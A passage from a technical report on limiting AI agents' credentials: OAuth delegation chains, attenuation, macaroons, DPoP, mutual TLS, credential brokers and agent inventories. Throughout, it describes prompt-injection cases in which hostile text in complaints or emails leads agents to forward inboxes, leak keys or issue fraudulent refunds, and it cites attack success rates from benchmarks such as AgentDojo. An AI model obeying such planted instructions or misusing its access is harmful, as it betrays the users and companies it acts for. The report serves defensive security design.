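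## Limiting what an agent may do and pass on to other agents

Federation shortens a credential's life, but an agent with a credential that lasts an hour can still damage every repository a company owns. Suppose the customer's double payment came from a bug in the invented company's `billing` repository, and a developer named Dana asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent needs to read that repository and push one branch to it. But if it connects to GitHub as an ordinary OAuth app, it needs the `repo` scope to access private code, and that scope lets it read and write to every repository Dana can reach. GitHub also offers a newer kind of app whose tokens can be limited to selected repositories, but somebody at the company has to choose it and set it up.

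The shared Artifactory credential in the OpenAI incident was too broad in the same way, since agents that only needed to install packages could also write files.

### Scopes, targets and structured requests

A scope is usually a short label, such as `repo` or `files:read`. Each service defines what its labels cover, and a token carries the labels that a user or administrator approved. Labels are easy to check but clumsy for fine distinctions. If the company had 400 repositories and wanted to control access to each one by scope alone, it would need 400 labels for reading and another 400 for writing.

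A program can also name the service where it intends to use the token. The authorisation server puts that service in the audience claim, so the customer database rejects a token meant for the code host. The claim doesn't limit the token to one repository, and it is less restrictive when a program names several services at once. Jones's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), the standard for trading one token for another, treats such a request as asking for every requested scope at every named service. An agent that requests `read` and `write` for both the code host and the database is therefore asking to write to the database, even if it only needs to read there.

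An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets the program name the action and the object separately:

```
{
  "type": "code_repository",
  "actions": ["read", "push_branch"],
  "identifier": "example-co/billing"
}
```

This describes Dana's request almost exactly. The extension supplies the field names, but the code host has to define and enforce the `code_repository` type. Until it does, the agent has to use the broader labels.

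### Acting as Dana or on Dana's behalf

With impersonation, the agent gets a token that names only Dana, so the code host can't tell the agent from Dana. With delegation, the token names both and shows that the agent is using Dana's authority. Impersonation is still common, but South wants delegation to replace it.

Token exchange supports both delegation and impersonation. For delegation, the agent program sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies Dana, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The actor token could be the agent's JWT-SVID if the server accepts those. The server checks both tokens and, if its policy allows, issues a new one that names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor, in an `act` claim. If the program sends no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Dana's own token can also contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies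 who may act for Dana, so the server can refuse anyone else.

Now suppose Dana's request goes to an orchestrator, which starts a coding agent, which starts a test agent. That takes three exchanges:

| Exchange | Subject token | Actor token | Actors in the new token, latest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana's login token | Orchestrator's | Orchestrator |
| 2 | Result of exchange 1 | Coding agent's | Coding agent, orchestrator |
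| 3 | Result of exchange 2 | Test agent's | Test agent, coding agent, orchestrator |

The last token nests the actors inside one another:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "aud": "code-host",
  "scope": "billing:read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
    }
  }
}
```

A token passed between agents should list only the receiving agent as its audience. Otherwise the coding agent could skip its token exchange and use the orchestrator's token, which may have a wider scope, directly at the code host.

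Under the standard, the code host decides whether to allow the request by considering only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Suppose the company doesn't want its web-research agent, which reads text from strangers, to start anything that changes code. If that agent appears in the middle of a chain, a code host that follows the standard will ignore it. The company would have to enforce its rule at the authorisation server, which can refuse the exchange. The nested history is still useful in logs.

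Relying on that history carries a risk because the server signs the finished token, but the standard doesn't require each agent to sign its own step. A service that relied on the full chain would be trusting every server that had handled it. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating a chain across several exchanges. Their IETF draft proposes six sets of rules. Some disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. Partial disclosure would suit a company that doesn't want to show suppliers the names of its internal agents. Otsuka and colleagues likewise find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but lacks a way to chain several.

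### How authority shrinks along the chain

Token exchange allows the new token to have a narrower scope than the old one, but doesn't require it. Attenuation is the rule that an agent can hand on only authority that it has itself. If *A* is the set of things an agent may do, then for every parent and sub-agent:

*A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(parent)

An authorisation server can limit each sub-agent to permissions that are both held by its parent and allowed by its own role. In the bug-fixing case, the orchestrator has permission to read `billing`, push to it and run its tests. It starts two sub-agents.

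| Sub-agent | Its role allows | It receives |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Read `billing`, push to `billing`, read `payroll` | Read `billing`, push to `billing` |
| Test agent | Read `billing`, run `billing` tests, publish packages | Read `billing`, run `billing` tests |

The sub-agents don't get access to `payroll` or permission to publish packages because the orchestrator never had either. Even if they cooperate, their combined permissions can't exceed the orchestrator's. But this limit applies only to permissions passed down the chain, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from using tokens they found on the internet.

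If the coding agent starts the test agent instead, the test agent gets only read access to `billing`, because the coding agent can't run tests and so can't pass that permission on. An agent near the top of a chain therefore has to hold every permission that the agents below it will need, which makes the orchestrator the most valuable one to hijack. The company could instead have the authorisation server grant the test permission directly from Dana's authority, but then the coding agent's permissions would no longer limit what the test agent can do.

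The subset rule also lets a parent pass on everything it has. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that under a version of this rule a compromised agent's reach can't grow from one step to the next, but notes that it can stay the same. In Muruaga's design, prohibitions accumulate down the chain, so a sub-agent inherits every ban on its parent.

Limits on quantities need more than the subset rule. If a billing agent may refund up to $100 and starts ten sub-agents with the same limit, each satisfies the rule, but together they can refund $1,000. In Muruaga's design, sub-agents inherit a record of how much of the limit the chain has already used. Sub-agents that run at the same time would also need to draw on one shared total.

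### Narrowing a token offline or at a server

With token exchange, somebody has to contact the authorisation server for each new sub-agent. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The issuer signs the original with a secret key *K*. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current signature as the key for a new one:

```
signature 0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
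signature 1 = HMAC(signature 0, "repository = billing")
signature 2 = HMAC(signature 1, "read only")
```

HMAC is a function that combines a key with a message, and nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the key. The sub-agent receives both restrictions and signature 2. It can add a third restriction, but it can't remove "read only", because that would require signature 1. The code host has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request meets each restriction.

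Any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key or has to ask a service that has it. Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token with the issuer's public key but can't use that key to create tokens.

Offline narrowing suits agents that start helpers every few seconds, and it keeps working when the authorisation server is down. But the server isn't notified of the sub-agent, so it can't check the sub-agent's role, refuse the delegation or record it. The parent can also pass on the token without narrowing it. A hijacked orchestrator could pass on its original macaroon, and the code host would accept it, because an ordinary macaroon is a bearer token.

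A central server can require a narrower scope at every exchange, but it adds a request for each sub-agent and has to stay available. At the rate calculated earlier, almost seven new agents a second, the invented company could easily handle the extra requests, and it would get a record of which agent started which. It should probably use the central server by default and keep offline tokens for sub-agents that run for only a few seconds.

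Neither method chooses the right initial scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one system that matches scopes to the meaning of a task and then issues macaroons. The signatures stop a sub-agent from widening its scope, but they don't help if the original scope was too wide.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them. The name comes from a 1988 account by the programmer Norm Hardy. A compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing records were in another file in that folder. A user who couldn't write to that file directly asked the compiler to save some output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

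A billing agent that obeys instructions hidden in a customer's complaint can use its database access on behalf of a customer who has none. Checking only the agent's permissions won't prevent this, because the agent does have access. A delegation token lets the database also check whether the support employee the agent is acting for may see the records. The agent then can't exceed the employee's rights, but it can still misuse them.

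Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without breaking either rule. Muruaga's system keeps a history of each session and refuses prohibited pairs of actions, so an agent that has read confidential data can't send an external email afterward. In the tests, each area of work needed between three and nine prohibited pairs. Muruaga acknowledges that an attacker can get past this check by splitting the two actions across separate sessions.

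### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current rules date from 28 July 2026. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Tool servers that run on the agent's machine and communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the local environment. Many of the leaked keys described earlier came from those local settings.

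A remote server that does use authorisation follows OAuth. The agent's program has to name the server when it requests a token, and the server has to reject any token issued for a different audience. The server also must not forward the agent's token to another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) explains that a server that needs to call GitHub has to get a separate token from GitHub's issuer. So a dishonest tool server can't use Dana's token anywhere else if the other services also check the audience.

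The same document covers a confused deputy problem specific to MCP. Some servers relay requests from many agent programs to an outside service, using one fixed identity for all of them. The outside service may then treat a stranger's program as one the user has already approved. The rules require such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered program before forwarding the request.

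The rules on scope are looser. They let an agent gain authority as it works, through a procedure called step-up authorisation, whereas attenuation reduces authority as work passes down a chain. Suppose Dana's agent starts with `files:read`. When it tries to change a file, the server refuses and names the missing scope, `files:write`. The agent's program then requests a new token with both scopes, and Dana approves it in a browser. If the agent later needs to comment on an issue, the next token has three scopes. The procedure has no step for giving a scope back, so by the end of a long task the token permits everything the agent has needed at any point.

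According to the Model Context Protocol's release notes (2026), the July revision also moved the tool's name into the request headers, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the whole request. The name doesn't identify the repository, though, so the gateway still has to read the rest of the request to keep Dana's agent inside `billing`.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledge in a roadmap dated 16 November that its authorisation rules assume a person with a browser, while the caller is increasingly an agent whose user isn't present (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The planned work includes narrower authority for sub-agents, based partly on token exchange. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and they describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment.

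### Experiments with automatic least privilege

Writing a policy by hand for every task would often take longer than the task. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the policies. In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy allows Slack posts only to that user. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

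A conventional logic solver compares each proposed policy with the previous one. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately, but somebody has to approve a change that adds any. A hostile message might cause the model to propose a new permission, but the model can't grant it.

Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as useful as before. Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically in these tests, so the results show how well the model writes policies but not how much protection approval adds. When a person reviewed the additions, the attack success rate fell to zero.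 The main tests also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Muruaga set a harder test by assuming that the attacker already controls the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call. With the rules in place, the success rate for data theft fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the area of work, to zero. The rate for destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the rate for tampering, such as creating false calendar events, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same kind of action as the user's real task, so the rules couldn't separate the two.

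The protection against data theft depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On a separate benchmark, removing one pair from the list let 39.9% of data thefts succeed. Even with the full list, 60.4% of attacks that needed only one permitted action succeeded.

The rules also stopped legitimate work. Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task:

| Area of work | No rules | Rules, nobody to approve exceptions | Rules, with simulated approval |
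|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all tasks, the loss was 13.9 percentage points without approval and 8.6 with it. When Muruaga ran Progent on the banking and office tasks with hand-written policies, both systems blocked every attack and were about equally useful. One person designed and ran these tests, and all the tasks were synthetic.

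Whether newer models still need such rules depends heavily on the attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tried a standard AgentDojo attack on two models that were current in July, using the banking tasks, and none of the attacks succeeded when the models had no defence. With a built-in defence that marks outside text as untrusted, one model did slightly worse, and two of 20 attacks on it succeeded. A strict list of permitted actions could not lower the undefended models' attack success rate, which was already zero, and it cut completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The list did block seven tool calls that the attacker wanted and the models attempted. The test used only 20 pairs of task and attack per condition.

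*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026) found that carefully crafted attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average against four models, including GPT-5, when the agents chose one step at a time. The rate was 79.05% when the agents first wrote a plan.

Both the models and the attacks differed. *aiAuthZ* used a published attack that developers have had time to train against. Muruaga cites a larger contest, with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which attacks succeeded against every model at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even the lowest rate matters for the billing agent, because any customer can send it text. At that rate, about five out of 1,000 hostile complaints would succeed. Strict rules seem worth some loss of usefulness for that agent, but probably less so for an agent that reads only text written by its own user.

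### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

A common objection to least privilege is that nobody knows at the start what an agent will need. An agent fixing a bug, for example, might find it in `billing` or in a library that five other repositories share. Zhou and Zhang argue that the authority an agent needs depends on the plan it chooses, so permissions for one plan may not fit another. MiniScope, one of the systems they survey, selects permissions to match a proposed plan, but the plan can change once the agent has read the code.

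*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) considers it impractical to list every action an agent may take. It proposes limiting which resources the agent can reach, using the company's existing access rules, such as "edit proposals but not budgets". These limits are easier to write in advance because a company usually knows which data is sensitive, even when it can't predict how an agent will work.

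*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes letting an agent's authority shrink and grow during a task, within a fixed ceiling. For example, if a trading agent got approval for an order just before the market became unstable, a gateway would reject the waiting order and require a new decision. Shajari tested the idea only in simulated trading.

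Someone has to decide when an agent's authority may grow. South warns that people will face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex, and that broad approval in advance conflicts with least privilege. Only 6% of Progent's policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but if each of the invented company's 2,000 agents proposed five changes an hour, the company would still have to answer 600 requests an hour, or ten a minute. The experiments don't show how carefully people would read them. Muruaga simulated the approvals, and a reviewer in a short trial is likely to be more alert than an employee doing routine work. Shi and colleagues list mistaken approvals among Progent's limitations.

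The company can reduce the number of requests by deciding routine cases in advance. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, a system that applies a user's standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant, which can consult the user. For the bug in `billing`, a standing rule could let the agent read that repository and the libraries it uses, and push a new branch. Pushing a branch is low-risk only if the company's AWS trust rule accepts jobs from the main branch alone.

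The agent would then need approval only to open another repository or to merge its fix, and each request should name the repository and the action. Dana would normally review the merge anyway, so fixing a typical bug would add no prompts. Hostile text in the `billing` code could still lead the agent to write a harmful fix, which Dana would have to catch in that review.

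## Keeping usable keys out of the agent's hands

A token limited to the `billing` repository is still worth stealing if a copy works elsewhere. An agent can usually read its own files and environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts), and it can repeat anything in its context. Suppose hostile text in a complaint leads the invented company's billing agent to send all of this to a stranger. The harm depends on whether the stranger can use the copied token from another machine, how long it works there, and what the agent can still do from where it runs.

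| What the agent has | Does a copy work elsewhere? | For how long? | What can the agent still do from where it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Yes | Until somebody withdraws the key | Anything the key allows |
| Short-lived bearer token | Yes | Until it expires, perhaps in ten minutes | Anything the token allows |
| Sender-constrained token with a readable private key | Yes, if the agent copies the key too | Until the token expires, or longer if the key can obtain new tokens | Anything the token allows |
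| Sender-constrained token with its key in hardware | Only with proofs that the hardware signs for the thief | Until the token or the proofs expire | Anything the token allows |
| Handle from a credential broker | No, if the broker ties it to the agent's session | Not applicable | Any request the broker's policy allows |

The last column hardly changes. A hijacked agent can misuse its access under all of these designs, so narrow permissions remain necessary.

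### DPoP, step by step

The standard way to make an OAuth token sender-constrained over ordinary web requests is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) define it in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, also known as RFC 9449. Suppose the company puts a web gateway in front of its customer database. The billing agent's program would then read a payment record like this:

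1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key. It asks the authorisation server for a token and attaches a proof, which is a small JWT that contains the public key and a signature made with the private key.
2. The server checks the signature and issues a token that contains a hash of the public key.
3. The program signs a new proof for its request to the gateway and sends it along with the token.
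4. The gateway checks that the key in the proof matches the hash in the token, and that the proof fits this request. If any check fails, it refuses.

The proof in step 3 would contain these claims:

```
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://payments.example.com/customers/4817",
  "iat": 1780000000,
  "jti": "q7Zk2mX9vT4bLs8N",
  "ath": "<hash of the access token>"
}
```

The proof contains the method and address of the request, the time of signing, an identifier that the program never reuses, and a hash that ties the proof to one token. Somebody who finds only the token in a log can't use it, because they can't sign a proof.

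A thief who copies both a token and a fresh proof can do slightly more, because they can reuse the pair for the same method and address until the proof expires. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting proofs for only seconds or minutes. The gateway can also store each proof's identifier and reject repeats, though this is difficult when several servers handle requests to one address without sharing records.

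The proof doesn't cover the request's body, so a proof made for a $10 refund would also be valid for a $100 refund sent to the same address. It also leaves out the part of the address after a question mark, so if the gateway used addresses such as `/payments?customer=4817`, a thief with a fresh proof could change the customer number. The encrypted connection normally prevents outsiders from capturing a proof in transit, but a compromised proxy inside the connection could make either change. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, that can also cover the body.

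An agent could also sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and takes them to another machine. The gateway can prevent this by sending the program an unpredictable value, called a nonce, that the next proof must contain. Without a nonce, these proofs work until the token expires, which is another reason to keep tokens short-lived.

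The protection also depends on the service that receives the token. A service that supports only bearer tokens would probably accept a DPoP token without proof, so a copied token would work there. A service that supports both must refuse a DPoP token presented as a bearer token. The company can test this by sending a real DPoP token without proof, which the service should refuse.

### Binding a token to a certificate

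In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. An authorisation server can put a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token, and the database then accepts the token only over a connection that uses that certificate. The billing agent could use its X.509-SVID for this, so it wouldn't need another key.

Requests carry no separate proof that an attacker could capture or replay, and the connection protects the whole message, including the body. But a gateway that ends the agent's connection and opens its own breaks the link, as it does for SPIFFE certificates. Kasselman and colleagues add that some serverless platforms, which run code without giving the customer a fixed machine, also hide the identity used in the connection. A token tied to one certificate also stops working when that certificate is replaced.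 SPIRE replaces certificates every 30 minutes by default, so the agent would need a new token at least that often.

Mutual TLS is probably the better choice for agents that connect directly to the company's own services, and DPoP for requests that pass through gateways. DPoP also suits outside services that support it but whose operators don't want to manage client certificates.

### When the agent can read or use the private key

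Neither method helps if the agent can read the private key. The program might save the key in a file next to the token, or a coding agent might run a command that requests the key from SPIRE's node helper. A thief with both the key and the token can sign proofs anywhere, so the token is as easy to steal as a bearer token. If the same key also identifies the agent to the authorisation server, the thief may also be able to obtain new tokens.

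A security chip or similar hardware can hold a key that no software can export. A program sends data to the hardware and gets back a signature. Kasselman and colleagues recommend this kind of storage where it is available, but their draft doesn't require it.

But a chip can't distinguish a proper request from a harmful one. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client can have the key sign new proofs for as long as the client is online, then use them from their own device. If hostile text takes over the billing agent, the stranger could get signed proofs by sending requests to the agent. Hardware does make the theft end sooner, because once the company shuts down that agent, the stranger can get no more signatures and has only the proofs already signed.

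Otsuka and colleagues argue that enforcing a unique identity for each running agent requires hardware binding. In a fleet, hardware solves only part of the problem. If the company runs 2,000 agents on 100 machines, about 20 agents share each machine's chip. The chip can hold a separate key for each agent, but the operating system still has to identify which agent is requesting a signature. Two copies of an agent on the same machine might therefore both be able to use its key, though a copy moved to another machine would lack it.

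*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes limiting what the hardware will sign. It borrows from passkeys, the login keys on people's phones and computers that each work with only one website. Each agent key would work with only one service, and trusted software, not the agent, would choose which service to contact. A person would sign a statement of what the agent may do, and could approve individual actions from another device. These limits would stop a hijacked agent from getting signatures for a service outside its task, but a harmful request to the right service could still go through unless somebody had to approve it.

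### How a credential broker works

Many services support neither DPoP nor mutual TLS. The company's outside payment processor, for example, might accept only a static API key. A credential broker can hold that key and make requests for the agent, which never sees it. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a prototype called *CapSeal*. With it, the billing agent would issue a refund as follows:

1. The agent's program opens a session, and the broker uses the operating system to identify the process that is calling.
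2. The program asks for permission to send refund requests to the processor, and names the stored key without seeing it.
3. The broker checks its policy, which may require a person's approval, and returns a handle. This is a reference to the permission and is useless outside the session.
4. The program sends the refund request with the handle.
5. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the request isn't a repeat, and that the agent is within its quota. It also checks the method, address and headers, and whether the body has the expected format.
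6. The broker adds the real key, sends the request, removes any credentials from the reply, and returns the rest to the agent. It also records the action.

Remote login needs a stricter approach. SSH agent forwarding, a common tool, lets a program use a login key without reading it, but the program can then log in anywhere the key works. Jin and colleagues instead have the broker run approved commands itself, after checking that it has reached the right machine.

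Scripted attempts to make an agent reveal a web service's API key succeeded every time against two setups that gave the agent the key, and never against the prototype broker. Because the attempts were scripted, the 100% rate is weak evidence of how often a real model would reveal a key. The broker's result follows from its design, because the agent never has the key.

Another test covered attempts to use the credentials at the wrong address or for a forbidden command. Every attempt failed with or without the broker, so the test doesn't show that the broker's rules prevent misuse. The SSH tests for key theft don't show that the broker helps either, because no setup leaked a key.

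### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines a broker with a method for choosing permissions. It is designed for a person whose agent uses services such as Gmail and Slack. The agent first submits a plan, and MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it. If the user hasn't already granted these, MiniScope requests them, and the user can allow them once, for this session or always. The agent then receives a session token and attaches it to each tool call. MiniScope checks the call against the granted permissions, replaces the session token with the user's real credential, and forwards the call.

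Replacing the real credential with a session token stops the agent from submitting a harmless plan and then using the credential for something else. But the token appears to be a bearer token within MiniScope, so another program that copied it and could reach MiniScope might be able to use the same permissions until the session ended.

MiniScope compares permissions by counting how many kinds of call each one allows, and prefers the combination with the lowest total. This is quick, but a permission that allows only deletion would count as less sensitive than one that allows ten harmless lookups. Zhu and colleagues say developers can use a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that they don't discuss whether only one combination can have the lowest total. If two tie, the software's choice between them may matter to the user.

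The method still found excess permissions in real products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested permissions for 50 kinds of call, although its advertised tools needed only 32. The extra calls included changing and deleting email. Asking a language model to choose the permissions worked less well, as even the commercial models found the smallest set only 70% to 83% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated three months of Gmail requests. Between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing confirmations, but by then had granted the agent every permission it had requested.

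### How much delay a broker adds

The delay depends mostly on what the broker checks. *SUDP* (2026) describes a protocol in which a user approves an exact operation and a separate program, which holds the credential, carries out only that operation. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) covers changes to cloud systems. Its broker verifies a certificate, checks the current state of the system, and obtains a temporary credential for each change.

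| System | What it handled | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Web request to a server on the same machine | 0.15 ms |
| Jin and colleagues | SSH command over an open connection | 0.21 ms |
| *SUDP* | Web request on one machine | 0.76 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Change to a Kubernetes cluster | 28.2 ms |
| *Sovereign Execution Broker* | Change to an AWS firewall rule | 136.9 ms |
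| Zhu and colleagues | Whole task in one app | 120 ms |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole task across several apps | 320 ms |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because some measure one request and others a complete task. None includes time for human approval, which could easily exceed all the rest. Even at the slowest rate for a single change, 50 changes would add about seven seconds to an agent's wait. That seems acceptable for most of the invented company's work, since MiniScope's test tasks took three to five seconds each even without a broker.

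### Brokers in production

GitHub uses this approach in Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents as automated jobs. The usual arrangement is risky because the agent shares a machine with the rest of the job and can read its environment variables, settings and logs (InfoQ, 2026).

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company keeps tokens away from an agent. The agent runs in its own container behind a firewall. Its requests to the model pass through a proxy that holds the model provider's token. Its requests to GitHub pass through a gateway to a separate tool server, which holds the GitHub token. The agent can therefore use both services without reading either token.

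GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets is less useful, because coding requires broad access to compilers, scripts and the repository. The arrangement also depends on the firewall, model proxy and tool gateway, which GitHub's documentation identifies as privileged containers that the rest of the system has to trust.

Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers, has a similar separation. The program that calls the model is separate from the sandbox where the agent's code runs, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says this keeps the sandbox "far away from your credentials". Pluto Security, which tested the service, reports that a proxy outside the sandbox adds the customer's stored credentials to requests, and considers this the service's strongest security property. Customers can also run the sandbox with Vercel, a cloud company whose firewall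 adds the credentials as requests leave, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*.

Pluto Security also found that the sandbox could reach the whole internet unless the customer turned on network limits, which worked well in its tests. Without those limits, a hijacked agent still couldn't send a stranger the database key, but it could read customer records through the proxy and send those.

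### What a broker can't do, and what it costs

A broker is useful only if the agent has no other way to get the credential. Zhou and Zhang therefore list mediated use as a condition for MiniScope and SUDP to work. Mediated use means that every use of the credential goes through the intermediary. If the payment processor's key is also in an old container image, the agent can take it from there and contact the processor directly, so the company has to give the broker a new key and revoke the old one.

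The broker also has to handle each service differently. Adding a key to a web request is easy, but AWS requires a signature calculated from the secret and the request, so the broker has to compute it. A PostgreSQL login uses a different protocol. Checking the request body takes more work, because somebody has to define a valid refund request and update the definition when the payment processor changes its API. Without that check, the broker is a general proxy that adds a powerful key to whatever the agent sends.

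Removing credentials from the reply is similarly difficult. The broker can search for the credentials it holds, but it may not recognise one that the service has just created. Many services accept requests to create an API key and return the new key in the reply. If the policy allows such a request, the agent gets a working key through the broker and can copy it anywhere.

Most importantly, a broker can't detect whether a permitted action is harmful. If the billing agent may refund up to $100, hostile text could lead it to refund $100 to a thief. The request would have a valid handle, the right address and a correctly formatted body. Only a tighter rule, such as limiting refunds to confirmed double payments, or a requirement for human approval would stop it.

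A central broker holds the fleet's credentials, so the company can cut off an agent in one place. But an attacker who takes over the broker can use every credential it holds, and if the broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops. Jin and colleagues call their broker a high-value target, and their design doesn't protect against an attacker with full control of the machine it runs on. They suggest running the broker in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the operating system can't read. That would protect the stored keys, but a hijacked agent could still send permitted requests.

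Another option is to put a small broker next to each agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) proposes this for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where an audit found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file. Each agent would send its requests to a broker in a neighbouring container, which would add the key and forward the requests only to approved addresses. Maiti describes the move to these containers as planned, so the paper's results come from the earlier setup.

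At the invented company, this arrangement would put a copy of the payment processor's key next to each of the 300 billing agents. One broker for each kind of agent seems a better compromise. If the company has ten kinds, it would run ten brokers, and an attacker who took over the coding agents' broker wouldn't get the payment processor's key.

### Isolating a service that all agents share

Like Artifactory at OpenAI, the broker has to be reachable by every agent and has to reach outside services itself. A flaw in such a service can give any agent the service's own access, which is usually wider than the agent's.

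The company should therefore treat the broker as a separate system that agents may attack. The broker should run on machines where no agent can execute commands, and its administration pages should be unreachable from the agents' network. It also shouldn't store text from one agent where another can read it, because agents could use that text to pass messages. Its own signing keys must stay out of any cache that agents can open.

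The broker also has to stop agents from using one another's handles. If it recognises them only by a shared service account, one billing agent may be able to use another's handle. Tying each handle to a session helps, but Jin and colleagues' design doesn't cover how to separate different customers or groups within one broker. A company that runs agents for several clients should probably give each client its own broker.

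### Secrets in prompts, memory and logs

A key that the company has moved into a broker can still reach the agent as ordinary text, through the error messages and saved notes described earlier. A developer may also paste it into the agent's instructions to get a test working. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the software used to build agents still handles secrets in ad hoc ways. The basic reason to remove secrets from an agent's context, which Noyan gives in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, is that the agent can't misuse a credential that isn't there, however it reasons.

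Logs need similar care because engineers, monitoring software and sometimes other agents read them. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction or increase a payment. They advise logging an identifier or hash of the token instead. Investigators can still match requests that used the same token, but someone who reads the log can't use the token. Hashing is safe for long random tokens but not for ordinary passwords, because an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches.

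Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside a service. The service exchanges the agent's access token for one that covers a single transaction with fixed details, such as a $40 refund to one customer. Someone who found that token in a log couldn't use it to change the amount or start another refund.

The company can check its precautions by storing a fake key in the broker, running the agents' normal tests, and searching their prompts, saved memory and logs for that key. If the fake key appears, some tool or error message is leaking credentials, and the company can fix the leak before it exposes a real key.

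## Keeping an inventory and an audit trail

If the fake key turns up in an error log, somebody has to find out which agent leaked it, who is responsible for that agent and what else the agent can reach. The invented company runs 2,000 agents, so nobody will know this from memory. The company needs an inventory of its agents and their credentials, and an audit trail of what the agents did.

### What the inventory records

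If agent instances run for five minutes on average, the company starts 576,000 of them a day, too many for a person to fill in a form for each one. In a practical inventory, a person therefore writes and approves one record for each kind of agent, and the orchestrator automatically writes one for each instance.

| Field | Billing agent (written by a person) | One instance (written by the orchestrator) |
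|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amir, support operations manager | Copied from the billing agent's record |
| Purpose | Answer payment questions and refund double payments | One customer's March payments |
| Software and model | Approved program, instructions and model version | Versions actually loaded |
| Parent | Orchestrator | The orchestrator instance that started it |
| Credentials | SPIFFE ID, database role, broker policy | Certificate serial number, token identifiers |
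| Permitted resources | Payment records, refunds up to $100 | That customer's payments |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless Amir renews it | End of the task, or one hour at most |

At about a kilobyte each, the instance records would take up less than 600 megabytes a day, so storage is no reason to leave them out.

The inventory should list a named person as each agent's owner. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, quotes a commentator who wants someone to sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. If the inventory lists a team instead, each member can assume that a colleague is handling the agent.

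The version field matters when an agent's behavior changes overnight. If the company binds each identity to the exact code and model, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, the audit trail ties every action to the version that took it. This is difficult with a hosted model because the supplier may change the model without changing its name, in which case the company will record the same version before and after.

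### Creating, handing over and retiring an agent

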